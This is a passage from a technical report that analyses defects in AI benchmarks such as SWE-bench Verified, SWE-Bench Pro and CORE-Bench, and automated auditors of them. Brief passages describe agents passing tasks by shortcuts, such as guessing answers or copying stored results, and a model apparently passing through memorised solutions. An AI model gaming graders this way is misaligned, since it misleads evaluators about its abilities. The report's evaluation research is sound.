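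To illustrate the size of this trade-off, suppose that three annotators make mistakes independently, and that each wrongly flags 20% of sound tasks and misses the defect in 30% of defective ones. A task survives only if nobody flags it, so a sound task survives with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a defective task with probability 0.3³ = 0.027.

Under a majority vote, a task would be kept if at least two of the three annotators passed it. The probability of being kept would be 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 for a sound task and 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216 for a defective one.

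| Rule | Sound tasks kept | Defective tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of three | 51.2% | 2.7% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 21.6% |

OpenAI's rule suits someone with plenty of candidate tasks who wants a clean set, although more defective tasks will survive if the annotators tend to miss the same defects. It is a poor way to estimate how many tasks are defective. With the error rates above, a benchmark with no defective tasks would still lose 49% of its tasks, and one with 40% defective tasks would lose 0.6 × 0.488 + 0.4 × 0.973, or about 68%.

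*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers other programming languages, used a more lenient procedure. It followed OpenAI's annotation guidelines, but two annotators labelled each task and then agreed on a single label. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 candidate tasks, about two thirds, whereas OpenAI kept under a third of its own. Differences between the candidates may explain some of that gap.

### What the annotators found

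OpenAI flagged 38.3% of the 1,699 tasks for underspecified briefs and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. It removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other major problems, which left about 539. From those it selected 500, keeping as many as possible of the tasks that would take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

The two kinds of flag overlapped heavily. Annotators flagged the brief in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. These add up to 99.4%, but OpenAI removed only 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31.1% must have had both flags. At least four in five of the tasks with a flagged brief therefore also had flagged tests. One would expect this overlap if many of the defects were mismatches between the brief and the tests, which an annotator can describe as a gap in the brief or as an unfair test.

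Most of the flags were not unanimous. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper from Zhejiang University, found 61 tasks whose briefs all three annotators considered underspecified and 321 whose tests all three considered inadequate. OpenAI had flagged about 650 briefs and 1,040 sets of tests, so the annotators were unanimous on roughly 9% of the flagged briefs and 31% of the flagged sets of tests.

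*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur et al., 2025) measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and a little over 0.2 for the briefs. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they rely on a set of labels.

Annotators' complaints seem more trustworthy when they are unanimous. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models look for overly strict tests. They held back 67 tasks for checking, in which all three annotators had faulted the tests but not the brief. Both models flagged 65 of these, but they also both flagged 23% of the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept.

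It is harder to say how often all three annotators wrongly passed a task. The Zhejiang researchers reviewed the unanimous labels and removed 34 of about 1,050 favourable verdicts on briefs and 148 of about 660 on tests. They looked for briefs that put essential information behind an external link and tests that require an exact error message the brief doesn't give. They also removed tasks on which their two reviewers couldn't agree.

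Both published examples are debatable. In matplotlib-25859, the missing information is in a screenshot, and OpenAI had told annotators to assume that embedded images were visible. In the other, a Django task, the test expects a specific message about an invalid number. That message is the standard wording of argparse, the Python library that Django uses to read commands, so a fix that restored the normal error handling would print it automatically. The 148 removals are therefore better treated as evidence that reviewers disagree about exact messages than as a count of mistakes.

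### Whether the old set understated ability

With Agentless, the best of the open-source scaffolds OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used this difference as its main evidence that the original benchmark understated models' ability.

One objection to the screening is that it favored easier tasks. Annotators estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, compared with 91% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. By these figures, about 377 of the 1,699 original tasks would have taken more than an hour, and only 45 of those (12%) are in the final set, compared with about 34% of the shorter tasks. Epoch AI also describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

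This may be at least partly because long tasks really are defective more often, since a larger change gives a test more opportunities to check something the issue never mentioned. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports data that fit this explanation. Among tasks with unanimous labels, the average reference solution had 14 lines where the annotators accepted the tests and 78 where they rejected them. Even if the removals were justified, they still make the benchmark easier.

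To test whether scores rose only because SWE-bench Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, OpenAI compared scores within bands of difficulty. If that were the only reason, agents would do no better than before within a band, such as tasks that take between 15 minutes and an hour. OpenAI averaged results across several scaffolds and found that scores had risen within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks. Scores within bands did not rise on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset whose builders chose easier tasks.

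The shift away from long tasks is also too small to explain the doubling. In the extreme case, GPT-4o could solve no task that takes more than an hour. It would then have to solve 20.6% (16%/0.778) of the shorter ones to score 16% on the original benchmark. At the same rate, it would score 18.7% (0.91 × 20.6%) on SWE-bench Verified, far below the 33.2% it actually scored.

The bands are wide, which weakens the comparison within them. A 50-minute task is in the same band as a 20-minute one, and the screening may have removed more of the 50-minute tasks. Vague briefs should not have distorted the bands much, because OpenAI told annotators to estimate the time as if someone had already clarified what was wanted. There is little evidence about long tasks, since only 45 remained, and OpenAI ran each scaffold only once.

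The two scores also suggest that GPT-4o solved about 8% of the tasks OpenAI removed, since it solved 33.2% of the 31.7% that OpenAI kept and 16% overall. On that estimate, about a third of the tasks it solved on the original benchmark were ones the screening would have discarded. Some of those passes may have come from lucky guesses or lax tests, but many of the discarded tasks were probably usable, and OpenAI itself considers its filter likely to be overzealous. The original benchmark understated GPT-4o's ability, though probably by less than the doubling of its score suggests.

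### Labels and individual failures

GPT-4o still failed about two thirds of the 500 tasks, and the annotators' labels can't show why it failed any particular one. The annotators rated each task with reasonable solutions in general in mind, and never saw an agent's patch or trajectory.

A severity of 2 for the tests means that they would reject some reasonable solutions, but the patch an agent submitted may not be one of those solutions. Conversely, OpenAI kept tasks with a severity of 1, and by the definition of that rating, their tests may reject a correct but unusual solution.

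A label is still useful as background information, because a failure on a task that all three annotators passed is more likely to be the agent's fault than a failure on one that all three rejected.

### The labour, and an attempt to automate it

Oliva and colleagues estimate that the labelling took about 2,265 engineer hours, which is about 27 minutes per review, or four and a half hours per task in the final set.

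Seven software engineering researchers tried to repeat the process. They spent a week studying OpenAI's published labels and then used the same rubric on 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym, with two people on each task. The work took seven weeks and about 882 hours. They met at least weekly to discuss disagreements, but agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for briefs and from about 0 to 0.39 for tests. Agreement on tests was highest in the first week, when many of the tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and lowest when they reached a project they didn't know well. OpenAI's annotators may have had the same difficulty, since they weren't necessarily experts in the projects either.

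The team then built SPICE, a pipeline that uses language models to label tasks. A model judges the brief by reading the issue's title and description, using a checklist the team drew from the reasons OpenAI's annotators had given for 20 issues. The coding assistant Aider judges the tests by reading the files involved in the reference solution and the tests, along with a condensed map of the rest of the code. SPICE makes each judgment three times and takes the majority answer.

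With the best model for each job, SPICE's labels matched the annotators' majority for 87.3% of briefs and 68.5% of tests on 110 of OpenAI's tasks. Members of the team also checked 48 tasks by hand and agreed with 93.5% of the labels for briefs and 60% of those for tests. They could see SPICE's reasoning before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The result for briefs is less impressive than it looks, because approving every brief would match about 94% of the unanimous labels that the Zhejiang researchers collected. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) tested SPICE's prompt for briefs against the highest of the three severities, the standard that OpenAI had used. The prompt was right for 66% of tasks, compared with about 62% for approving everything, and it found only 34% of the briefs that OpenAI had flagged. They did not test the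 full pipeline, but the result suggests that SPICE could not have reproduced OpenAI's selection.

SPICE can also reject sound tasks. When the Zhejiang researchers ran it with three newer models on their cleaned Python labels, it wrongly flagged 7% to 29% of the sound briefs and 8% to 25% of the sound tests, depending on the model.

Oliva and colleagues put the cost of SPICE at $5.10 for 1,000 tasks, compared with about $100,000 for human annotators, so it could be a good way to choose which tasks a person should read first. Disagreement among SPICE's three runs is also a warning sign that its label may be wrong. Where the reviewers rejected SPICE's label for a set of tests, the runs had agreed no better than chance, while agreement was much higher where the reviewers accepted the label.

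## Re-examining the tasks that strong models fail

OpenAI's annotators rated SWE-bench tasks without seeing any agent's work on them. An auditor can instead have a capable model attempt every task and study only those it doesn't solve reliably. For each one, the auditor compares the brief, the hidden tests, the reference solution and the failed attempts to judge whether a fair test would have accepted the work.

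Re-examining only the tasks that strong models fail saves a lot of reading, because a task that a model solves reliably is at least possible. The failed attempts are also useful evidence. A person reading a test file can easily overlook that it depends on one arbitrary name, but the problem is hard to miss once a sensible patch has crashed on it.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It had at least six experienced software engineers independently review each of the 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

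Running each task many times makes it less likely that a model fails every attempt through bad luck. If a model has only a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that it fails all 64 times is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. But OpenAI selected the 138 tasks because o3 did not solve them consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them in some runs.

| What the engineers found | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
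|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of unstated requirements | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other material defects | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material defect | 40.6% | 56 |

The first three rows add up to 59.4%, or 82 tasks. OpenAI considers these extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for the most capable model or person.

### A required name and two missing issues

OpenAI's example of an overly strict test is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of classes. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable should hold. In the user's example, the argument "a" has the hint "str" and a default of None, and the user wants the diagram to show something like "a : String".

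An engineer could make this change in several ways. The accepted fix puts part of the work into a new function, get_annotation, which the hidden tests import by name. If that function doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file, so those tests never check the agent's diagram, which may be exactly what the user wanted.

The log looks much like the one from Qwen3.6-Plus's falcon.testing failure on RoadmapBench, but the RoadmapBench brief named the module. The pylint brief doesn't mention get_annotation, and the function was not in the code the agent received. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating it anyway, but a model that did so would pass partly on a lucky guess.

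The example of an unstated requirement is sympy-18199. SymPy's function nthroot_mod is meant to find whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function omits the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. For nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17), the answer should include 0, because 0⁵ and 289 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

Fixing this takes little more than a check for that one case. However, the pull request resolved three issues, and the brief includes only the last. The developer had also extended the function to composite moduli (values of p that are not prime), and the hidden tests cover all three issues. Supporting composite moduli takes considerably more mathematics. One standard method is to factor p, solve the equation for each prime power, and combine the results. An engineer told only about a missing zero would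 have no reason to write this. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

### What the 59.4% refers to

The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. The 82 defective tasks are 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The true share is at least 16.4%, since the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have overly strict tests that o3 passed because it happened to choose the same implementation as the developers. Tests that accept wrong work would be even harder to find by reviewing failures, because o3 would tend to pass them.

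The figure also counts defective tasks, not failed runs, and o3 may have made mistakes of its own in some of those runs.

All 82 tasks had passed screening by three annotators in 2024. If 40% of the original candidates were defective and the annotators had the error rates used in the earlier illustration of the screening rule, only about 3% of the surviving tasks would be defective. The audit found roughly five times that share, so the annotators probably either missed a larger share of the defects or tended to miss the same ones. For example, all three could overlook an imported name near the top of a test file.

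### Epoch AI's lower estimate

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025) had used a similar method in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were defective. They examined by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is defective. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved, the total is about 10%.

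The 10% figure implies a pool of about 140 hard tasks (50 defective tasks divided by 0.35), which is almost the same size as OpenAI's. The audits therefore differ mainly in how often reviewers found a defect in a hard task, which was 35% of the time for Epoch AI and 59.4% for OpenAI. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because if the 40 tasks were a random sample, finding 14 defective would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 22% to 50%.

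A more likely reason for the difference is that six engineers and a second team find defects that a smaller review overlooks. Leniency also doesn't explain it, because Brand and Denain were deliberately strict to estimate an upper bound. For example, they rejected one task because the issue mentions a failure with negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes, which a careful engineer might well have fixed in the same edit.

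Brand and Denain were also reassured because maintainers had accepted every change in the benchmark, but an accepted change can still come with tests that don't match the issue text.

*SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page about its own runs of the benchmark, now carries the rating "Flawed", although it still quotes the estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, for example when a test needs network access. Agents had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one run elsewhere, so these environment faults depend partly on who runs the benchmark. A count of defective briefs and tests would miss them.

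### Why defects account for more failures as agents improve

Let d be the share of a benchmark's tasks that are defective, and assume that agents always fail them. Let c be the share of sound tasks that an agent solves. Out of all the tasks in the benchmark, the agent then fails a share d because they are defective, and a share (1 − d)(1 − c) that are sound. Defective tasks therefore make up this share of its failures:

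d / (d + (1 − d)(1 − c))

As the agent improves, c rises and the second term in the denominator approaches 0, while d stays the same. The share of failures that occur on defective tasks therefore rises towards 100%.

A weak agent would have failed many of the defective tasks even with fair tests. If a repaired task is as hard as an average sound one, the agent would solve a share c of the repaired tasks, so repairs would turn a share dc / (d + (1 − d)(1 − c)) of its failures into passes. With d = 10%, the results are:

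| Sound tasks solved (c) | Benchmark score | Failures on defective tasks | Failures that repairs would turn into passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 30% | 14% | 5% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% | 29% |
| 95% | 86% | 69% | 66% |

Given the same ten defective tasks in every hundred, a task defect would usually explain a failure by the strongest agent but not one by the weakest.

The February audit shows the same effect. If all the defective tasks were among the 138, o3 consistently solved 362 of the 418 sound ones, so c was 86.6%. With d at 16.4%, the formula gives 59.4%, which necessarily matches the audit because both inputs come from its counts. About one in six tasks in the benchmark were defective, compared with about three in five of those that o3 did not consistently solve.

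Agents do not always fail defective tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the benchmark's solutions in training. An agent scoring 80.9% fails just over 95 of the 500 tasks. If it failed all 82 defective tasks, they would account for 86% of its failures. If it solved 31 of them, the other 51 would account for 53%.

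### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced it as a harder benchmark with more diverse tasks and code that models had not yet seen. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

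An automated filter examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In the first review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and search the project's code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were broken.

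In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the brief, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories from the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement about what is wrong with a task, not whether anything is wrong. The engineers often gave a task several labels, which made some overlap more likely.

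Much of the difference between 200 and 249 comes from tests that check too little. The engineers named these as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agent-assisted review. If the totals include all of these tasks, removing them leaves about 180 and 170, so the two reviews roughly agree on how many tasks have other defects. Tests that check too little cause false passes, so they can't explain why an agent failed, and the 30% estimate is therefore too high to use as d in the formula.

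Even the lower count, 170, includes tasks that agents can pass. An agent that failed all 170 could score at most 76.7%, but the best agent scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have known or guessed what the tests required, or the briefs may have been misleading without ruling out the right answer.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more defects among them. None of the 286 flagged tasks had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label. This may be because the filter was very accurate or because the engineers were inclined to find fault. OpenAI could have distinguished these explanations by mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers which they were.

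A random sample gives tasks that agents pass the same chance of inspection as tasks they fail. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, using the AI model Claude for the analysis. One task requires the forum software NodeBB to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so an agent could ignore the main requirement and still pass. An auditor who looked only at failures might never open this task.

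Another task in the sample, from the flipt project, has the opposite problem. Its tests require the operator "is not one of" to return false when the value is 3 and the list doesn't contain 3. The project's developers later fixed this mistake, but the benchmark uses the old tests. Correct solutions fail these tests, so a review of failures has a good chance of finding the defect.

### From "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts"

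OpenAI renamed two categories of defect between its audits. It changed "narrow tests" to "overly strict tests", but still attributed the fault to the test. When it changed "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts", however, it attributed the same kind of defect to the prompt instead of the test.

In February, sympy-18199 was an example of a test that checked too much. Under the July terms, its prompt is underspecified because it leaves out two of the three issues. The task and the mismatch between its prompt and its tests have not changed.

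The change in names greatly affects any count of faulty briefs and tests. Under the February names, 75 of the 138 audited tasks had faulty tests, which were too narrow in 49 tasks and too wide in 26. Under the July names, those 26 would count as having faulty briefs instead. A reader who compared the two audits by name alone might conclude that SWE-Bench Pro has worse briefs than SWE-bench Verified, when part of the difference comes from the names.

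The two categories may also differ slightly in what they include, because the July one applies only when the missing requirement can't reasonably be inferred, and OpenAI's February description of wide tests doesn't include that condition.

### Defects that weaker agents never reached

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a paper's code, data and README file, and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results, such as which line in a plot is highest.

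When researchers built the benchmark, the best accuracy was around 20%, and agents often failed because they could not resolve conflicts between software versions. An agent that fails this way has no result to report, so a mistake in the answer key doesn't affect its grade.

By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on CORE-Bench with a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who submitted the scaffold, told the benchmark's team about several grading errors. In the post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team says it checked the answers by hand, graded eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. These changes raised the score to 95% and left only two of the agent's roughly ten failures.

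Some of the errors came from a reasonable attempt to allow for small variations. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, which is the average of the three results plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation. If all three results were identical, the standard deviation was 0 and the interval shrank to a single number, so an agent failed even if its answer differed only by a tiny rounding error.

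In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later examined the logs of successful runs as well as failed ones. They used a language-model tool to flag suspicious runs, then manually inspected every flagged task and every task with an incorrect grade. They compared the grade with separate judgments of whether the agent had reproduced the paper properly and whether it had done the final computation correctly.

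If a failed agent had done both correctly, they blamed the question, the answer key or the grader. If the task was solvable and the agent had got either part wrong, they blamed the agent. They also looked for agents that had passed by guessing or by copying a result already stored in the paper's files.

The re-examination found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had a wrong answer in the key. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. For example, one question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. Altogether, 31 tasks had some flaw.

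The December review was a search for reasons to overturn failures, so it could only raise the score. The shortcuts make some of the passes doubtful, and an audit of failures alone would have missed most of the shortcuts.

Agents' runs also exposed a defect in one task that the builders' checks had missed. The code had given the same answer in all three of the builders' runs. Several capable agents then failed the task without any apparent mistake, which prompted the researchers to recheck the answer key. They ran the code twice more and found that its answer could change from run to run.

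A single round of inspection may not be enough. Nadgir and colleagues also prepared a set of tasks from other fields, including physics and engineering. After inspecting the logs of three agents, they removed some tasks and corrected others, which left 24. They then ran 12 more agents, and the failures led them to remove five more tasks and regrade another.

The corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard has 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task with at least one of the three scaffolds the researchers tried with that model. None of the tasks is therefore impossible, though some may still be needlessly strict. The researchers also classified 56 failures that remained in their comparison of models and scaffolds. In 18, the agent reported the wrong quantity or made a mistake in the computation, and in 14 it ran out of time while trying one unsuccessful fix after another. They attributed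 only three to slow-running processes in the environment.

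## Using language models to audit briefs and tests

A language model that can open files can read every task in a large benchmark, including those that agents pass. OpenAI's investigator agents audited part of SWE-Bench Pro in this way. In 2026, several research groups built agents that audit benchmarks in many fields and measured how often the flaws these agents reported were real.

### How an auditing agent works

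Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit. A user gives it a benchmark's name and web address, and the audit then proceeds as follows:

1. A collector agent downloads the benchmark and writes a script that lists every task in one standard format. Each entry contains the brief and the locations of the tests, the reference solution and the environment files. The collector also leaves notes, such as which file contains the grading code.
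2. An auditor agent begins a fresh session for each task and opens the listed files.
3. The auditor compares the brief, tests, environment and reference solution, using the same rubric for every benchmark.
4. It reports each defect with a category (instruction, environment or evaluation), a severity from 0 to 2, the files that support the claim, an explanation of why the defect matters, and a suggested fix. If the files don't support any complaint, it returns an empty list.

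In the main study, the auditor was Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. An audit cost about $0.60 per task on average.

One of its findings concerns install-windows-3.11, a Terminal-Bench 2 task that uses QEMU, a program that simulates a computer. The brief asks for a way to send keyboard input to the simulated machine from outside. QEMU offers several, but the test tries only a connection through the file /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock. The auditor found that path in the test and the reference solution but not in the brief. It reported a major instruction defect and suggested either adding the path to the brief or making the test look for any working connection, and a human reviewer agreed.

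The tool has two modes. In *static mode*, the auditor reads only the task's files. In *trajectory mode*, it also reads recorded runs, including the agent's messages and actions, its final work and the test output. Static mode works before any agent has tried the task, but trajectory mode can reveal problems that appear only when the task is run, such as an environment that changes during the attempt. Dan and colleagues similarly audited task files and failed runs separately for SWE-Bench Pro V2.

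### Who asked for the missing piece

In the rubric's version of the competent-worker test, the auditor imagines giving the brief, without the tests, to five competent developers. The task has a defect if most of them would write something the tests reject. The defect is minor (severity 1) if a developer could find the expected approach with some deliberate work, such as reading the project's history. It is major (severity 2) if no amount of expertise could make up for the missing information, or if the tests check something other than what the brief describes. A hard but clear task scores 0, as does a task with a vague brief but an obvious standard solution.

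The agent is at fault if it ignores a stated requirement, makes a mistake unrelated to the brief's clarity, wastes time on an inefficient strategy, or fails to use a standard technique. Incomplete work needs more care, because an agent that has built only part of what the tests check can look as though it gave up early. The auditor therefore has to check whether the brief asked for the missing part. If it did, the agent should have built it, but if only the tests require that part, the task is defective.

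An agent working on sympy-18199 may add the missing zero root but not support composite moduli. Its patch looks incomplete next to the reference solution, but the brief asked only for the zero root.

A finding of a task issue doesn't establish why a particular run failed, because missing information counts as a task issue under the rubric even if the agent's work was also flawed.

The rubric is also inconsistent about what a developer may look at. One part allows information from the brief, the supplied files or ordinary domain knowledge, but another imagines five developers who see only the brief. Two auditors could therefore disagree about the customer export whose expected order was visible only in the project's other exports.

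### Results from 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from the release reports of five recent models and from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The auditor reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major issue | Tasks with only minor issues |
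|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Multimodal | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

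The kind of defect also varied by type of task. In mathematics tasks, which usually have a short answer that a program can check, 65% of the major issues were in the instructions. In retrieval and safety tasks, grading accounted for more than half, probably because many of these tasks need a language model or a detailed rubric to judge a long answer. Environment problems were nearly absent from plain question-and-answer tasks and more common in tasks where an agent has to run software.

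The high rates for safety and medical benchmarks come partly from benchmarks in which the auditor objected to almost every task, including 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench and 195 of 200 in ClinBench. One faulty grading script can produce a finding for every task that uses it, and one misunderstanding by the auditor can produce as many false findings. These rates therefore rest on fewer independent judgments than the number of tasks suggests.

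The static audit probably misses many defects in coding tasks. It reported major issues in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and minor ones in 36 more. OpenAI's engineers had reviewed only 138 of these tasks and found 82 defective. Even if all 21 major cases were among those 82, the audit would have rated only about a quarter of them major. On SWE-Bench Pro, it reported major or minor issues in 227 of 731 tasks (31%), which is close to OpenAI's estimate, but it reported major issues in only 85.

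### Precision and recall

An auditor can raise false alarms and overlook real defects. *Precision* is the share of its findings that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real defects it finds. If a benchmark contains 16 real defects and an auditor reports ten, eight of which are real, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%.

Recall is harder to measure because it requires a list of all the real defects, and nobody has one. As a substitute, Wang and colleagues extracted 21 issues from fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed. The auditor, using Claude Opus 4.6 in trajectory mode, identified the same root cause in 14 of them, a strict recall of 66.7%. In three more, it detected the same problem but described it differently or didn't formally report it. Including these gives a partial recall of 81.0%.

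One of the four complete misses was in the task query-optimize. The grader checks that the agent has left a database file unchanged, but the brief never forbids changing it.

Distinguishing strict from partial matches matters because an auditor can flag a defective task for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite Task Verification Bench, a test of auditors in which counting every flag on a defective task as a detection overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points.

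The Terminal-Bench maintainers made their fixes independently of Auto Benchmark Audit, but they used their own language-model auditing agents to look for tasks to repair, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Their list of fixes may therefore over-represent defects that language models tend to notice, which would make the recall figure too high.

To measure precision, human reviewers checked samples of the findings:

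| Findings checked | Number | Strict precision | Partial precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The samples are small. If the reviewers drew them at random, the 73% precision in the sample of 56 is compatible with a true precision of about 60% to 83%, and the 92% in the sample of 25 with about 75% to 98%. The difference may also come from the benchmarks rather than the mode, since the reviewers didn't check the two modes on the same tasks. None of the 12 benchmarks is from the safety or medical domain, where the study found the highest defect rates, so those rates are the least tested.

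A human reviewer may reject a finding even when it cites exact lines of code. In one Toolathlon task, the brief tells the agent to prefer official web pages as sources for a table of AI models. The auditor pointed out that the answer key listed a private user's web address for one model, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The human reviewer disagreed.

The two modes also produced different lists of issues. On average, static mode rated as major 53% of the major issues found in trajectory mode, ranging from 29% to 63% across benchmarks. Static mode also found some problems that trajectory mode did not, especially ambiguous metadata and test material that agents could see. Running both modes would find more defects than either alone, but would also produce the false alarms of both.

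### BenchGuard and the four parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler auditor called BenchGuard. It gives a language model the brief, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment settings, and the model compares them in a single call. The model works in six phases. It determines what the task requires, checks the reference solution, the grading, the brief and the environment in turn, and then merges any findings that the same repair would remove. BenchGuard also runs some ordinary automated checks alongside the model.

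Under an explicit rule in BenchGuard's prompt, file names and column names don't count as missing from the brief if the agent can discover them by looking, but undocumented choices of method do. When a defect could belong to either the brief or the reference solution, the model assigns it to the brief, and BenchGuard's counts of faulty briefs depend partly on this choice.

The group first applied BenchGuard to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had reviewed. The benchmark's authors confirmed 12 defects that the audit found. In one, the brief named a file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution read one recorded at 100 hertz. In another, the brief required drugs to be given in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script checked for their ordinary names.

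The best single model found 10 of the 12 defects, but this doesn't measure recall properly, since the list contains only defects that the audit had found. A better test came from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly matched 13 (54.2%). Five models together matched 20 (83.3%) for under $15 in total, but they produced 383 findings, including many duplicates, that someone would have to sort.

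When both used the same model, Auto Benchmark Audit matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and as many ScienceAgentBench defects as BenchGuard did. An agent that explores the files may be more useful on large codebases, but a two-issue lead on BIXBench is too small to establish an advantage.

Tu and colleagues report how many findings matched the experts' revisions, but they don't call this precision, because the experts may have missed some defects. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples that the brief never mentions. All five models reported this, but the finding counted as unmatched because the experts had not. The group sorted all 272 unmatched findings to see how common such cases were. Only 24 were strong candidates for real defects, and these came from five tasks. Most of the others were complaints about grading with no demonstrated effect on scores, objections to defensible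 scientific choices, or requests for information the agent already had.

BenchGuard leaves people to decide which findings are real and whether to adopt the suggested repairs. Tu and colleagues recommend human approval because a repair changes what the benchmark measures. For example, in the task with the dropped samples, someone has to decide whether to document the removal or keep the samples, because the files alone don't show which is scientifically right.

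### Auditing as part of maintenance

A task that was sound at release can become defective later. Packages change, web pages disappear, and new agents find valid solutions that nobody anticipated. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had more than 50 open user reports of task defects within months of its release. Buchanan and colleagues therefore designed an audit that maintainers can repeat.

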